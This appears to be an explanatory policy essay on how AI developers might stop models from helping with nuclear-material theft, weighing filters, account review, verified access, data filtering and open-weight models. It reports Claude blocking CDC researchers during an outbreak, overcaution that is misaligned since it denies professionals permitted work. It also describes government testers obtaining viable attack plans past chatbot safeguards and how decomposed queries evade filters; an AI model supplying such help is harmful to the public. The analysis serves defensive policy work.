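Filters can catch only some help with deceptive procurement. A sham company needs help with the same forms as honest applicants for the thousands of American licences for radioactive materials. Their requests differ in whether the stated facts are true, which a model usually can't check. The model can refuse to forge a licence, and a classifier can be stricter when a request names a dangerous material. Catching the rest depends on a regulator who visits the premises or a supplier who checks the licence.

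Checking the model's answers may be the most useful way to catch help with choosing a target. The Vienna experts wanted models not to reconstruct non-public information about a site, and a classifier could enforce this by reading each answer before the model sends it. An input filter such as HaloGuard can't, because a harmless question about a plant's published documents may produce an answer far more revealing than any one of those documents. But someone has to define which conclusions are too sensitive without giving the developer a list of every site's weak points.

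Insider recruitment is the hardest of the five to filter. A message to an employee who has money troubles could come from a worried manager, a friend or a plotter. The only nuclear clue might be the employer's name, and a plotter needn't give it. A developer can train a model to refuse to write threats, bribes and blackmail in any setting, which would also prevent many ordinary crimes. But the developer can't make the model bad at writing friendly, persuasive letters without also making it worse at much of what people pay for.

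Legitimate traffic on these subjects is growing quickly. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports on an AI assistant built for the staff of American nuclear plants. According to Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), which quotes the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, nearly all 94 US reactors have had the chance to bring AI into their operations this year, and most have done so. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) describes how the US regulator, the NRC, uses AI to speed up its licensing work. Staff at these organisations ask about access, shifts, licences and shipments as part of their jobs, so as more of them use AI, a smaller share of such questions comes from thieves.

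### Harmless parts that add up

A person planning a theft could ask about a site's public history, its contractors' working hours, the rules for transporting metal and the layout of nearby roads. Each question might also come from someone with an innocent purpose, such as a student, a contractor, a haulier or a cyclist. A filter that judges each message separately has no basis for blocking any of them, because the harm lies in one person wanting all four answers.

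A reviewer can learn more by looking at a user's questions together than one at a time. If one account in 100,000 belongs to a plotter, and each of several questions is five times as likely to come from a plotter as from anyone else, then one such question raises the chance that the user is a plotter to about 1 in 20,000, which would not justify blocking anybody. Five questions raise it to about 1 in 33, and eight raise it to 80%.

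The example is exaggerated because it treats the questions as independent. A security manager who asks one of them is quite likely to ask the other seven, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing new from that person's eighth question. Looking for this pattern would therefore flag security staff as well as thieves.

Even so, account review fits acquisition better than a topic filter does. A reviewer can see the whole series of questions, and can catch a plot late and still prevent the harm. The company can't take back a correct answer about weapon design, which is useful to the recipient as soon as it arrives, but a theft plan still has to be carried out. Smirnov's thefts lasted five months, and in many of the recorded cases a tip or an unrelated police inquiry ended the plot. A company that recognised a plot within weeks could close the account and alert the authorities in time. It would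 need strong evidence before reporting anyone, since passing on flags that are wrong 99% of the time would waste police time and put innocent people under suspicion.

Recent tests by the US government's auditors suggest that speed will still matter. In spring 2026, investigators for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with attacks using homemade bombs or against the electricity grid, though not with nuclear scenarios. All four services' safeguards reacted, variously by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators still got a feasible plan from each in less than 12 hours. The models combined existing information, which GAO thinks might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

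ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that some of the answers covered purchases and ways of avoiding police attention, two subjects close to acquisition. The companies told GAO that they had since strengthened their safeguards. The tests were small, with one run on each service and no comparison group without AI. The results are still a bad sign for filters against theft planning, because a request about a bomb has an obvious subject, while most thefts would give a filter fewer signs to detect. A review a few days later would have been too late to withhold the plans but might have stopped someone from using them.

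### Letting the right people through

Verified access could spare professionals from refusals and also make account review more accurate. Suppose a reviewer finds 100 accounts with a suspicious pattern of questions about one site, of which one belongs to a plotter and 90 belong to people who work in nuclear security. If those 90 had already proved who they were, the reviewer would have only 10 accounts to examine, and the chance that any given one belonged to the plotter would rise from 1% to 10%.

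Without such a system, AI can block people who have a legitimate need for help. The Next Web reported that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Similarly, a nuclear plant's security team might be unable to get help on the day it discovers that material is missing. Specialists also want to use AI for protection. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design* announces a webinar whose topics include using AI to monitor nuclear material and facilities.

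Verified access is weak against insiders, because an employee like Smirnov would have passed an identity check. Verification should therefore loosen the rules only as far as a person's work requires. A customs officer may need to discuss detectors but not the staffing of a vault. The developer should also keep reviewing verified accounts. An employer could receive the logs from these accounts, much as it already controls who enters the building, though a small regulator might not want an American company to hold a record of its security concerns.

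The same model can also serve customers with different thresholds. *HaloGuard 1.0* returns a category and a confidence score, and the application determines whether to allow the request, block it or send it to a human. A consumer chatbot could block a question at a low score, while a system inside a nuclear plant could answer the same question and record it.

### Leaving information out of the training data

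If a developer leaves dangerous documents out of a model's training data, a jailbreak may have nothing to reveal, and the protection adds no cost each time someone uses the model. Khlaaf's objection to the classifier implies that a model can be safe because its training data lacks such documents, perhaps by accident, whereas filtering would exclude them deliberately.

Filtering training data is best suited to narrow technical knowledge, such as the design of a weapon component. Among the five kinds of acquisition help, it could do most to limit help with choosing targets and questions about detectors, where a limited set of documents may hold the sensitive details. It can't do much about recruitment or deceptive procurement, because no developer could remove everything that teaches a model how offices work, how people respond to flattery or how to write to a supplier, and trying to would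 produce a bad assistant.

Filtering also covers only what a model has memorised. Many models can now search the web and read documents, so they can still find public information about a site even if their training data never included it. Outsiders would have trouble checking a developer's claim that it had filtered its data, because the commercial developers that GAO met for an earlier report gave only high-level information about what they train on.

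### What open-weight models leave for refusals to do

Most of these safeguards do not come with an open-weight model, and nobody can withdraw the model once copies exist. Classifiers with published parameters, such as HaloGuard, help honest companies that run open-weight models for their customers, but a terrorist group running its own copy would have no reason to install a classifier.

How much this matters depends on what such a model can do. Suppose that 20% of groups would succeed at some task with ordinary tools, and 40% would succeed with the best commercial model if it refused nothing. If 22% would succeed with an open-weight model, refusals by the leading companies could prevent up to nine-tenths of the increase. If 35% would, refusals could prevent only up to a quarter of it. Running a large model also takes some skill and expensive hardware, so refusals might stop less capable groups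 in either case.

The gap between open and commercial models probably differs among the five kinds of help. Open-weight models that people have already downloaded can easily write a polite letter to a licensing office or a friendly message to an employee. Refusing such requests therefore withholds little from anyone determined, however important the letter is to the plot. The strongest models have a much larger advantage in combining thousands of documents into a comparison of sites, or in keeping a long plan consistent over weeks. Commercial developers can still withhold useful help by refusing these tasks, at least until open-weight models catch up.

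A developer that wanted to prevent the most harm would therefore probably put its first dedicated effort into answers that piece together how a real site is protected, even though the record of deceptive procurement alone would suggest starting with false applications. It would leave those mainly to regulators, who can visit an applicant's address. GAO's sham companies showed that false documents can work, at least for radioactive sources, but a leading AI company can do little to stop people from writing them. It has more power over help with target choice and long-range planning, although the evidence of harm there is weaker.
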